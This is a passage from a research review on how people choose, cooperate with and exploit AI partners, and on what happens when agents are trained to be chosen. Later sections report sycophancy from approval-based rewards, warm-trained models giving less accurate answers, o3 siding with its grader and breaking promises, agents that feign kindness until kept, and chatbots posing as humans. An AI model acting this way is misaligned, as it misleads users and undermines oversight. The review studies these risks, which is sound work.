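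| Condition and rounds | Chose a bot | Chose a person | Kept the points | Chose the bot when offered one of each (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, hidden, all rounds | 41% | 45% | 14% | 46% |
| Study 2, labelled, first two rounds | 36% | 53% | 11% | 33% |
| Study 2, labelled, second half | 54% | 39% | 7% | 65% |
| Study 3, hidden, second half | 50% | 41% | 9% | 59% |

In the first two rounds with labels, selectors preferred people even though they expected to earn more from bots (13.7 points, against 12.1 from people). By the last round, they expected 18.2 points from bots and 13.4 from people, and their estimate for bots was much more accurate. They had also learned to believe bots' promises and to discount people's.

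It is less clear whether selectors stopped minding the label or still minded it but chose bots for their higher returns. A selector who would prefer a person at equal returns could still choose a bot that returns 7 points more than its rival. The researchers could use the data to settle this by repeating the conference paper's test on the later rounds with labels and checking whether selectors who expected equal returns from a bot and a person still chose the person.

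The last row of the table qualifies the main finding, because selectors came to choose bots more often over 18 rounds even without labels. Labels therefore speed up the learning, but people can apparently do some of this learning without them. Jiang and colleagues also found that selectors in the hidden condition became more inclined to keep their points, especially if their guesses about returns were furthest off. By the published rates, however, selectors in that condition still kept their points in only about 9% of second-half rounds.

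Human candidates hardly responded to being passed over. In Study 2 they returned less as the game went on, which made up for being chosen less often. In Study 3 returning less no longer made up for this, and they earned less in the second half.

### People labelled as AI

The bots in Jiang's experiments were more generous than the people, so the experiments cannot show the effect of the label when behaviour is the same. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, isolated that effect by using no AI. Their 2,234 human participants bargained in groups of three, and each saw the other two labelled "Human" or "AI". Nobody knew their own label. After the experiment, only 9% said they had doubted that the players labelled "AI" were AI.

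Each group played ten rounds with the same members and labels. In each round, the players had up to two minutes to divide 12 points by moving around a grid in which every cell stood for a different split. A deal needed at least two players to stay on the same cell for ten seconds, and it could leave the third player with nothing. Each point was worth 25.5 pence at the start of the round and steadily lost value as the round went on.

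The researchers measured partner selection in two-player deals in which one player had faced a Human and an AI and could have dealt with either. Players labelled Human made 62.9% of these deals with the other Human. Players labelled AI made 52.8% of theirs with the Human, which is not reliably different from half.

The two percentages come from different groups. A player labelled Human faces one opponent of each kind only in a group of two Humans and one AI, and a player labelled AI only in a group of two AIs and one Human. A deal between two players with the same label counts twice, once for each player. Correcting for this double counting gives each pair's share of the two-player deals.

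| Group | Two-player deals that left out the odd one out | If every pair were equally likely | Average earnings per round, Human | Average earnings per round, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Humans, one AI | about 46% | 33% | £0.88 | £0.66 |
| Two AIs, one Human | about 31% | 33% | £0.87 | £0.76 |

A lone AI was thus much more likely than chance to be left out, while a lone Human was hardly more likely than chance to get into a deal. In groups with two Humans and one AI, each Human sees one Human and one AI, so a preference for Humans draws the two Humans together. The same preference should have kept the AIs apart in groups with two AIs and one Human, but it barely did. This may be because players labelled AI kept about a quarter of a point less in deals with a Human than in deals with another AI, though that difference could be chance.

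Across both kinds of group, players labelled AI earned about 18% less than those labelled Human. The researchers calculated that 29% of the gap came from being left out of deals more often and 71% from getting worse terms when included. The terms were worse from the first proposal of the round. Players labelled Human who faced one opponent of each kind offered 3.3 points to the Human and 2.4 to the AI, and players labelled AI differentiated almost as much. Players labelled AI got worse terms even when all three players joined the deal.

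The labels changed how earnings were divided but barely reduced the total. Groups of three players all labelled Human earned a combined £2.42 a round, and so did groups in which one of the three was labelled AI. In the mixed groups, the player labelled AI earned less, and the other two together earned that much more.

Godazgar and colleagues also told some participants that the AI players were independent agents, and others that the AI players were making decisions on behalf of a person. The earnings gap was £0.16 in the first case and £0.15 in the second. This is surprising, because *Social Preferences Towards Humans And Machines* found that people treat a machine much better when they know a person will receive its earnings. The bargaining study does not rule out a modest benefit of this kind, and that study's instructions may have drawn less attention to who got the money.

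The earnings gap also did not clearly shrink over the ten rounds. In Jiang's game, selectors had a reason to change their minds with experience, since the bots paid more. Players in the bargaining game could learn only that those labelled AI were much like everyone else, which does not seem to have been enough to change their minds.

### Does revealing a machine always cost it cooperation?

In *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with either a person or a bot. They told about half of the participants the truth about which it was and misinformed the rest.

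Participants cooperated more with bots (46% of rounds) than with people (41%), whatever they believed about their partner. But believing that the partner was a bot lowered cooperation by about 10 percentage points, which cancelled the bot's advantage. The effect of this belief was not significant in the first round, but it appeared in the second and lasted until the end of the 50 rounds. Telling another 190 people that they would do better by treating the bot as a human did not help.

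The bot may have contributed to this. It ran on S++, an algorithm that learns during the game and lowers its payoff target when its partner defects. The lower the target, the less it pursues mutual cooperation. People who knew it was a bot defected more, which lowered its target. The bots in Jiang's game could not become less cooperative in this way.

Participants in the 2019 experiment also had only one partner, so those who distrusted the bot never saw how a person would have behaved in its place. Jiang's selectors repeatedly saw bots and people side by side. That comparison, and the bots' much greater generosity, may be why the bias reversed in Jiang's experiment but persisted in the 2019 one.

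More recent studies suggest that the penalty depends on how the machine behaves and whether it can talk. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,152 people. The researchers gave language-model agents different personas and told participants that the agents were machines. Players exchanged messages before each Prisoner's Dilemma. People cooperated with "fair" agents, which balanced their own interest against the common one, about as much as with other people. They cooperated less with selfish agents and also with agents that always cooperated, perhaps because some participants were willing to take advantage of them.

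In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas with GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, or with another person, and knew which kind of partner they had. People who could not chat with the AI cooperated in 49% of rounds, while those who chatted with it once before each match cooperated in 84%. Among people who could chat before every round, cooperation was about 8 points higher with the AI than with a human partner, but this difference was no longer reliable by the last three matches. No human pairs played without chatting, so the experiment cannot show whether people who cannot chat cooperate less with the AI than with a person, or whether chatting removes such a difference.

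People can come to favour an AI partner through experience even when it is no more generous than a human one. *Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?* (Tan, Li and Wu, 2025) found that participants in a repeated trust game trusted AI and human partners equally at first but invested more in the AI as the game went on. They were also more willing to invest again after the AI let them down than after a human did, and they revised their opinion of the AI less. They were more forgiving than the 2019 participants, and possibly less careful.

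All four of these experiments assigned people their partners. The results cast doubt on the idea that disclosure always reduces cooperation, but they do not show that people would choose a machine over a person.

### What a chooser has to see

Partner choice can reward good conduct only if choosers can connect a candidate with that partner's past behavior. In Jiang's hidden groups, selectors saw every return but could not easily tell which candidates would behave like the generous ones. The bots' good conduct therefore improved selectors' opinion of candidates in general, but when icons identified the bots, it improved their opinion of bots in particular.

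Labels that show only whether a candidate is human or a bot still do little to help an individual who returns more. Suppose that a human candidate returns 12 points, keeps 18 and has an even chance of being chosen over a bot. In Study 1, each extra point that selectors expected from a candidate multiplied the odds of choosing it by about 1.38. The table applies this figure to a candidate who raises their return from 12 to 17. If selectors can recognise the individual, they will expect 5 more points. If they can tell only that the candidate is human, they will expect 1 more, because the extra 5 points are averaged over the five humans in the group.

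| Candidate's return | What selectors recognise | Chance of being chosen | Points kept if chosen | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | | 50% | 18 | 9.0 |
| 17 | The individual | 83% | 13 | 10.8 |
| 17 | Only that the candidate is human | 58% | 13 | 7.5 |

Generosity earns money in the second row and loses it in the third, which may be why Jiang's human candidates did not compete with the bots. Each candidate would have paid the full cost of improving the reputation of people in general, but shared the benefit with four others. Jiang and colleagues suggest a similar explanation.

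The label may also stop mattering when people cannot tell who did what. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, put three people in a group with one bot, which they labelled as either human or AI. The players contributed to a common fund for ten rounds and saw only anonymous group results. People's cooperation depended on how the group behaved, not on the label. In such a group, a bot can escape blame for being selfish, but it also gets no credit for being generous.

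Being recognisable does not always earn an AI partner the same treatment as a human one. In Godazgar's study, players watched the same two partners for ten rounds and still made lower offers to those labelled AI. People may therefore choose a human over an AI that behaves just as well, and the AI may have to behave noticeably better to be chosen.

It is uncertain how far this applies to the agents in Coins. Jiang's bots were language models whose generosity came from their general training. They were not trained by reinforcement learning on the game or rewarded for being chosen. They could also make promises, while a Coins agent can show its intentions only by which coins it takes. The partners of S++, the only learning agent in these studies, could not choose whom they played with. No study seems to have offered people a choice between a prosocial Coins agent and a human player.

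## Do people choose prosocial agents to cooperate with them or to exploit them?

In all three Coins studies, people preferred the prosocial agents to the selfish ones. A prosocial agent leaves the participant's coins alone, which makes it a good partner for someone who plans to do the same. It is also easy to exploit, because it had little chance in training to learn how to respond to a player who takes its coins. People could therefore have preferred it either to cooperate with it or to exploit it.

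### Why the choice doesn't reveal the motive

Consider again the example round with ten coins of each colour, under the original rules.

| Participant's behaviour | Score with a prosocial agent | Score with a selfish agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes only their own colour | 10 | −5 | 15 |
| Takes every coin they can | 15 | 0 | 15 |

A prosocial agent is worth 15 points more than a selfish one to either kind of participant, and the difference is the same under the shifted rules. The preferences people stated in Studies 1 and 2 therefore aren't evidence for one motive over the other.

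In Study 3, participants chose between playing with an agent and playing alone. Any coin they could steal from the agent would also appear if they played alone, and they would have no rival for it. The agent added to their earnings only by collecting coins of its own colour, each of which gave them 2 points. Someone who cares only about money therefore has no reason to keep an agent just to steal from it, but they might keep it for the coins it collects and still steal other coins from it.

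Stealing a coin that the agent was about to collect earned the participant only one extra point, worth 10 cents in Study 1 and 2 cents in Study 2.

### Guilt and anger

McKee and colleagues quote six of the descriptions that participants wrote at the end of Study 1. The three about prosocial agents all relate to taking advantage of them, but the writers behaved differently. One found the agent "easy to pick on, even though I wouldn't do that". Another thought the agent was too nice and tried not to take many points from it. The third wrote "I stole some of their coins because it was easy" and felt "kind of bad" about it.

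The remarks about selfish agents are angrier. One participant called an agent "very hostile", and another felt almost as if it was "taunting" them. The participant who wanted to delete an agent complained that both players could have gained, which suggests that this participant had hoped for cooperation.

These remarks can't show how often people took the prosocial agents' coins. Participants in Study 1 described about 330 agents, and the researchers picked six of those descriptions as illustrations. Anyone who took an agent's coins without thinking much about it would also have had little reason to mention it.

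The published earnings are also inconclusive. If the players collect all of the roughly 18 coins in a round, participants who take only their own colour should average about 2 points across the selfish and prosocial agents, and those who take coins of either colour should average about 7. The average bonus in Study 1 works out at about 6 points a round, which suggests a lot of stealing. But scores reportedly rose by 27.3 points between the studies, and subtracting that from the average bonus in Study 2 implies an average of only about 1 point in Study 1.

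### Expecting kindness and taking advantage of it

Experiments with simpler games have measured exploitation directly. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) asked why people cooperate less with machines than with each other. People might expect machines to be selfish, or they might expect kindness and feel free to exploit it. In nine experiments with nearly 2,000 participants, the researchers told people whether their partner was a human or an AI and, in most of the games, asked what they expected the partner to do.

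In the Trust game, the first player can end the game at once, leaving both players with 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and 100 points for themselves with nothing for the first player. At 2 cents a point, betrayal earned the second player an extra 60 cents and cost the first player $1.40. The table gives the results for this game and four others, each played once.

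| Decision | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 56% | 55% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust, second player | 79% | 83% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 59% | 52% | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 67% | 70% | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 78% | 79% | 86% | 80% |
| Reciprocity, last move | | | 43% | 22% |

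People expected about as much cooperation from an AI as from a human, but they cooperated less with the AI in return. The gap was largest for second players in the Trust game, who already knew that the first player had trusted them. First players, who had nothing to gain by betraying anyone, treated humans and AIs alike.

In Stag Hunt, a player who defects against a cooperator outscores them but earns 50 points instead of 100. Few people gave up money to outscore an AI, which suggests that they weren't simply trying to beat it.

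Karpus and colleagues designed the Reciprocity game to test how people respond to a pure favour. The second player can give up control of the outcome but cannot earn more by doing so. The first player then either splits $2 equally or keeps it all. When the partner who had done them this favour was an AI, 22% of people shared the money, compared with 43% when the partner was human. Those who kept everything felt less guilty if their partner was an AI.

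When the researchers repeated two of the games with different descriptions of the AI, people again exploited it in the Trust game. The result for Chicken was less clear, because more people cooperated than before.

McKee and colleagues point out that the guilt their participants expressed conflicts with these findings. The results may still be compatible, because Karpus and colleagues compared guilt towards an AI with guilt towards a person, while the Coins studies had no human partners to compare with. Some participants may well have felt bad about robbing an agent but might have felt much worse about robbing a person.

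People's readiness to exploit machines also seems to depend on where they live. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* reports that people in the United States cooperated less with artificial agents than with humans, while people in Japan cooperated equally with both. The Americans felt bad about exploiting humans but not machines, whereas the Japanese participants felt much the same about both. The American results are the relevant ones because everyone in the Coins studies lived in the United States.

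### Liking an agent and betraying it

One might expect people to treat an agent well if they like it. The experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which people exchanged messages with language-model agents before a Prisoner's Dilemma, suggests that they may not. Participants rated the "cooperative" agents, which always kept their promises, as more trustworthy, likeable and fair than other participants rated their human partners. Yet they cooperated with them less than people cooperated with each other, by about half a standard deviation. (The gap for selfish agents was about one standard deviation.)

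A participant in Coins could have rated a prosocial agent as warm, chosen to keep it and taken its coins. Warmth ratings measure what people think an agent intends towards them, not whether they intend to cooperate with it or exploit it.

The "fair" agents, which people treated about as well as humans, had instructions to weigh their own interest slightly more than the common one, and they sometimes broke their promises. Wang and colleagues found that people cooperated most with agents that occasionally broke promises, and less with agents that never or often broke them. But this pattern comes largely from comparing three types of agent that also differed in other ways, so it doesn't show that a cooperative agent would do better by breaking a few promises.

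People's beliefs about other participants may also explain their choices. Participants earned a bonus for correctly guessing how often others in their situation had cooperated, and these guesses predicted their own cooperation better than any other perception the researchers measured. Guesses were highest among participants who met fair agents. Those who met cooperative agents were divided over whether others would cooperate in return or exploit the agents. People may therefore lack a shared idea of how to treat a machine that always cooperates. Fear of retaliation can't explain why people treated the agents differently, because participants had a new partner in every round.

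### Partners that can hit back

When two players meet repeatedly, a player who is betrayed can retaliate. *Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment from Jaume I University in Spain in which people played single and repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas with an artificial agent that played on behalf of a human. In single games, people were as likely to cooperate with the agent as with a person, unlike in the experiments by Karpus and colleagues. In repeated games with a limited number of rounds, they cooperated less with the agent than with a person.

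The researchers also recorded what participants expected their partner to do, and defined exploitation as defecting while expecting the partner to cooperate. Participants exploited artificial agents more often than they exploited humans, even though the agent acted on behalf of a person.

The 2026 experiment by Anwar and Georgalos is harder to classify, although its results initially look like exploitation. People who couldn't chat with GPT-5.2 cooperated in only 49% of rounds, even though the AI began almost every match by cooperating. Cooperation broke down in 64% of these matches, and the human defected first in nearly all of them.

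But defecting was a poor way to make money. Two cooperators earned 30 points each, two defectors 17 each, and someone who defected against a cooperator 37. After every round, the match had an 80% chance of continuing, so matches lasted five rounds on average. The AI mostly played tit-for-tat. Against a tit-for-tat player, someone who always cooperates earns an average of 5 × 30 = 150 points in a match, while someone who always defects earns 37 + 4 × 17 = 105.

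Participants who defected may have been greedy and shortsighted, or they may have feared that the AI would defect. Anwar and Georgalos didn't ask participants what they expected the AI to do, and they suggest doing so in future work. A single chat before each match raised cooperation to 84% and cut the estimated share of people who always defected from 40% to 2%. The chat didn't change the payoff from defecting, so many of these people had probably defected because they didn't trust the AI to cooperate, although promising to cooperate may also have made people feel bound to do so.

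When people could chat before every round, an estimated 40% of those playing with the AI cooperated unconditionally, compared with 15% of those playing with a person. With human partners, the most common strategy was tit-for-tat, also at 40%, which nobody seemed to use with the AI. This suggests only weakly that people were unusually generous to the AI, because the two strategies look the same until a partner defects, and fewer than one in six rounds with the AI came after a defection.

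### Exploiting one member of a group

In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, 236 people played in groups of three humans and one bot, and labelling the bot as an AI made no detectable difference to cooperation. In each round, every player had 100 tokens and could put any number of them into a common fund, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.5 and split equally among the four. A contributor therefore got back only 0.375 tokens for each one they put in. Some bots always contributed everything, others matched the group's average from the previous round, and the rest contributed nothing.

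A statistical test ruled out an effect of the label larger than 5 tokens. The bot's own strategy made little difference either.

However, participants in the group game couldn't exploit only the machine. Holding back also cost two other people money, so the results don't show that the same participants would have spared an AI they met alone. Playing in a group doesn't always protect machines, either. In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues used a similar game with almost 2,000 people, who cooperated less with partners they assumed to be machines. Letting players reward or punish each other increased cooperation with these partners, but the gap closed only when players could do both.

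### What the Coins data could show

These experiments suggest that people are most likely to exploit a machine when they gain from it, the machine can't retaliate and the two can't talk. Playing Coins with a prosocial agent fits this description fairly well. Participants couldn't send messages, and they had little reason to fear retaliation from an agent that kept leaving their coins alone.

Two differences from the Trust game may have protected the agents from exploitation. Stealing a coin in Study 2 gained a participant 2 cents, compared with 60 cents for a betrayal in the Trust game. Participants may also have thought less about what kind of partner they had, because the screen called the agents "co-player A" and "co-player B". One participant referred to an agent's "code", and another called an agent "he".

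The other experiments in this section did not let people choose their partner, so they show how people treat a generous machine but not why they would pick one. Study 3 could help explain that choice if the researchers checked whether participants who kept the agent had taken more or fewer of its coins than those who chose to play alone. The game must have recorded these pickups to calculate the scores. A wish to cooperate and a wish to exploit should produce different patterns among the roughly 150 people who played with a prosocial agent.

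| Participant's attitude | Agent's coins taken in the first round | Choice | Agent's coins taken in the second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to cooperate | Few | Keeps the agent | Few |
| Wants to exploit the agent | Many | Keeps the agent | Many |
| Regrets having exploited it | Many | Plays alone, or keeps the agent | Few, if the agent is kept |

The second round matters because of the last row. If people who had taken many coins tended to leave, they might have done so out of guilt rather than dislike of the agent.

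A simple count of coins taken would overstate exploitation, because under Study 3's shifted rules, taking a coin that the agent would have missed doesn't harm the agent. The researchers should therefore separately count the coins taken that the agent was closer to or already heading for. They should divide this count by the number of such coins that appeared, since some rounds offered more chances to steal.

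The same count would be useful in Studies 1 and 2. If the people who took the most coins from prosocial agents also preferred them most strongly, exploitation would probably be part of the agents' appeal. It couldn't be all of it if people who left those coins alone liked the agents just as much.

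## What happens when an AI is trained to be chosen?

The Coins agents learned only from points, not from people's opinions of them. McKee and colleagues suggest that developers could train agents on people's preferences instead. An agent would then earn reward when people liked it or chose to keep it. Developers already train language models in roughly this way, using reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the first model learns to write answers the second one rates highly.

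McKee and colleagues also repeat a warning, which they credit to Charles Goodhart and Marilyn Strathern, that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim for it. In the Coins studies, people's preferences were a fairly good guide to how an agent treated them, because no agent had learned to influence those preferences. An agent trained to be chosen might learn performed warmth, behaviour that makes it seem well-intentioned without making it treat its partner better.

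### Two ways to become more popular

The odds ratio for warmth in Study 3 was 2.10, so one extra point of warmth corresponded to a rise from 50% to 68% in an agent's chance of being kept. If warmth itself caused these choices, an agent could make that gain just by seeming warmer, without changing the participant's payoff.

Given the odds ratio for score (1.06), the agent would have to earn the participant about 13 more points to gain as much, a large improvement in a game where participants averaged about 31 points a round.

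Training changes an agent in small steps. A change in manner that adds a tenth of a point of warmth would raise an even chance to about 51.9%, and so would a change in play that earns the participant 1.3 more points. Training will favour whichever change is easier to find and costs the agent less. (The exchange rate is rough, because the two odds ratios come from separate models and sparing a participant's coins raises both warmth and score.)

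Participants who found an agent warm had usually lost fewer coins to it, and they may have kept it for that reason rather than for its warmth. If so, an agent that only looked warmer would not be chosen more often. Nobody seems to have trained a Coins agent on people's choices, so the effect of appearance alone is unknown.

### Why warmth is hard to fake in Coins

In the 1970s, the economist Michael Spence and the biologist Amotz Zahavi separately argued that a signal is convincing if it is harder to send for those who lack the quality it indicates. A selfish person can promise to be kind as easily as a kind person can. Signals this easy to send can still be informative when the sender has no reason to lie, but a sender who has a reason can easily fake them.

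In Coins, an agent can signal good intentions by leaving the participant's coins alone. The table shows what an agent gives up when it leaves a coin it could have taken.

| Rules | If the agent leaves the coin | Points the agent gives up | Points the participant gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The participant collects it | 1 | 3 |
| Original | Nobody collects it | 1 | 2 |
| Shifted | The participant collects it | 1 | 3 |
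| Shifted | Nobody collects it | 3 | 0 |

A selfish agent, whose reward is its own points, always gives up reward by leaving a coin. For a prosocial agent under the original rules, taking a coin is worth −0.71 and leaving it for its owner is worth +0.71, so the agent gains 1.41 by leaving the coin rather than taking it. Sparing coins is therefore the kind of signal Spence and Zahavi described.

This protection disappears if a developer rewards the agent for being chosen and ignores its points, because the agent then gives up no reward by sparing a coin, but the participant still benefits. Warmth is hard to fake in Coins mainly because the most obvious way to look considerate is to give the participant more points.

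The last row of the table is an exception. Under the shifted rules, a participant gains nothing when an agent leaves a coin that the participant was going to miss anyway, but they may still think well of the agent if they notice the coin. An agent trained to be chosen could learn to conspicuously walk around such coins. This might even leave the participant worse off, since they lose 2 points for every coin of the agent's own colour that the agent misses on the way.

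An agent can also behave well until it is chosen and then stop. Suppose an agent is rewarded for its own points over two rounds, can tell the rounds apart, and plays the second only if the participant keeps it. In the example round with ten coins of each colour, against a participant who takes only their own, the agent earns 50 points by sparing the participant's coins and 55 by taking all it can. Sparing them in the first round therefore loses it 5 points, but being kept lets it earn 55 in the second. On average, it earns more over the two rounds by sparing them first if that raises its chance of being kept by more than 5/55, or about 9 percentage points.

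The actual effect could easily be larger. The prosocial agents in Study 3 seemed 1.35 points warmer than the selfish ones. If each point multiplies the odds of being chosen by 2.10, that difference would raise an even chance to 73%. The agent would learn to be considerate in the first round and take everything in the second, when the participant would score 35 instead of 50. Its consideration in the first round would not prove good intentions, even if it meant giving up some reward, if the reward for being chosen were large enough.

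### A reward for thumbs-up

In conversation, a model can give an agreeable reply as easily as an honest one, and the agreeable reply may not help the user. An update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, illustrates the risk of training on users' approval. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users or flattered them too much. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

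OpenAI believes the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. Suppose, as an invented example, an honest reply scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.6 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.8 and 0.9. If approval has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the honest reply's total score is 1 − 0.4w and the flattering reply's is 0.8 + 0.1w. The honest reply scores higher as long as w is below 0.4. Several small changes that each look harmless could together raise w above 0.4.

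OpenAI's tests did not catch the problem. The model did well on the standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it before launch seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reactions. It completed the release on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing the update three days later. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

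This is a case history rather than an experiment. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, and published no figures on how much each contributed.

### People like to hear that they were right

Training on approval would encourage sycophancy only if people approve of it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested whether they do in three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined being in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 participants spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either affirmed or criticised what they had done.

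The table gives the estimated effect of affirmation, compared with criticism, on seven-point scales.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

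People therefore preferred the adviser that made them less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted it more.

In the first experiment, the researchers also varied the tone, making half of the replies sound like a close friend and half like a machine. Tone had no detectable effect on how participants judged the dispute, how good they thought the reply was, or whether they intended to return. Hearing that they were right won them over. A developer who tried to prevent performed warmth by making a chatbot sound less friendly would probably achieve little.

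The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) may exaggerate how much people prefer sycophancy to good advice, because its experiments had no balanced reply for comparison. The live chat instructions told the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", although the researchers had deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts. Some participants may have disliked this chatbot because it was unfair. Each participant also used only one version, and the experiments measured only how likely participants said they were to return.

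Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 language models and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In Reddit disputes where the community had blamed the person asking, the models took that person's side 51% of the time. We would expect this if training on human preferences makes models sycophantic, but the researchers did not compare models trained with and without such preferences.

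### Warmer models made more mistakes

A model can also become less accurate when its developers train it only to sound warm. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) instructed GPT-4o to make 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations sound warmer without changing their content. They then trained five language models on the rewritten replies. People who compared the models before and after this training found the retrained ones warmer.

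The researchers gave both versions of each model questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models made errors on 4% to 35% of questions, depending on the task. The warm models made more errors on all four tasks, and the increase was largest in medicine, at 8.6 percentage points. In some tests, the researchers added a personal remark or a mistaken belief to the question.

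| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The warm models were thus least reliable when someone was sad or mistaken, which is when a person may most need an accurate answer.

Retraining can damage a model whatever the new style, so the researchers also trained three of the models on cold versions of the same replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for one small model on one test. They evidently still knew most of the answers but were less likely to give them when doing so meant contradicting someone. (The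 paper's title is more cautious than that of the preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), which had tested the cold style on only two models.)

This is a clear case of performed warmth, since the models seemed better-intentioned while giving people worse answers. But the researchers trained them to imitate warm replies, not to win approval. The experiment shows what can happen when training makes a model seem better. The GPT-4o case suggests that rewarding approval can produce the same result without anyone intending it.

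### Models that side with their grader

An agent that has learned to please its evaluator behaves just like one that has learned to treat people well, as long as the evaluator rewards only good treatment. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to distinguish the two in language models. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described an automated grader that rewards finishing a task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then had to choose between finishing a coding task and keeping an explicit promise.

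A model that follows its developers should break the promise more often when the leadership wants the task finished, while one that follows its grader should do so more often when the grader wants it finished. The researchers tested an early and a late version from a training run of OpenAI's o3.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Odds ratio |
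|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late version was very honest when it had learned that its grader valued honesty, and very dishonest when it had learned the opposite. The researchers found a similar trend in 14 coding tests, where the documents described harmless preferences, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users or company leaders. When the documents described a conflict between two authorities other than the grader, the model's choices changed comparatively little.

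Both versions came from a training run without safety training, and Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the coding settings they tested. As a side effect, both sets of documents made the early version break fewer promises.

Applying this result to partner choice takes some extrapolation, since a program scored o3's work, not a person deciding whether to keep a partner. If the result carries over, a language model trained on people's choices would treat them well when it expected them to notice and reward good treatment, and perhaps not otherwise. The network in a Coins agent is far simpler and was not trained on text about graders. It could learn which behaviour people reward, but it probably could not form beliefs about what they want.

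### Can a model be both warm and accurate?

These experiments don't imply that warmth must reduce accuracy. When Ibrahim and colleagues instructed models to be warm instead of retraining them, the loss of accuracy was smaller and less consistent. They suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of kind but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, but they consider it an open question whether either would work.

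The experiments by Cheng and colleagues at least show that a single reply can be both friendly and critical. Some participants read a message that told them, in the voice of a close friend, that they were wrong. It affected their judgement about as much as the same criticism in a neutral voice. GPT-4o wrote these messages when instructed to, so the difficulty is getting a model to do this by default.

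A follow-up suggests that the training examples matter. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that warmth training also made models easier to manipulate into producing harmful content, though Ibrahim and colleagues had seen no such weakening in their own test of harmful requests. Cheung and Yang suspected that the training conversations, rather than warmth itself, might be the cause. They rewrote the users' side to be less agreeable and paired it with warm, calming replies, which they report helped in experiments on four models. Their work concerns safety and doesn't show that the same remedy would restore accuracy.

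In Coins, the two goals conflict less. Steady prosocial agents seemed warmer than trembling ones, probably because they took fewer of the participant's coins by accident. An agent that got better at leaving those coins alone should therefore seem warmer and be more useful.

### Does time expose pretence?

People who deal with a partner repeatedly have more chances to notice that its kindness is false. The GPT-4o episode gives some support to this idea, since the update passed a small trial but OpenAI recognised the problem within two days of the full release. However, OpenAI was monitoring feedback from a service with 500 million weekly users, so the episode doesn't show that a single user would have noticed, and OpenAI's account suggests that the people in the trial did not.

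A study of romance scams suggests the opposite. In these scams, criminals build an emotional bond with someone over weeks or months before asking for money, and they may let the victim withdraw some early "profits" to gain their confidence. The agent that spares coins only until the participant has chosen it uses the same strategy. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) had 22 people exchange messages for a week with two partners, a human and a language model posing as a human. Participants trusted the model more and complied with its requests 46% of the time, compared with 18% for the human operators.

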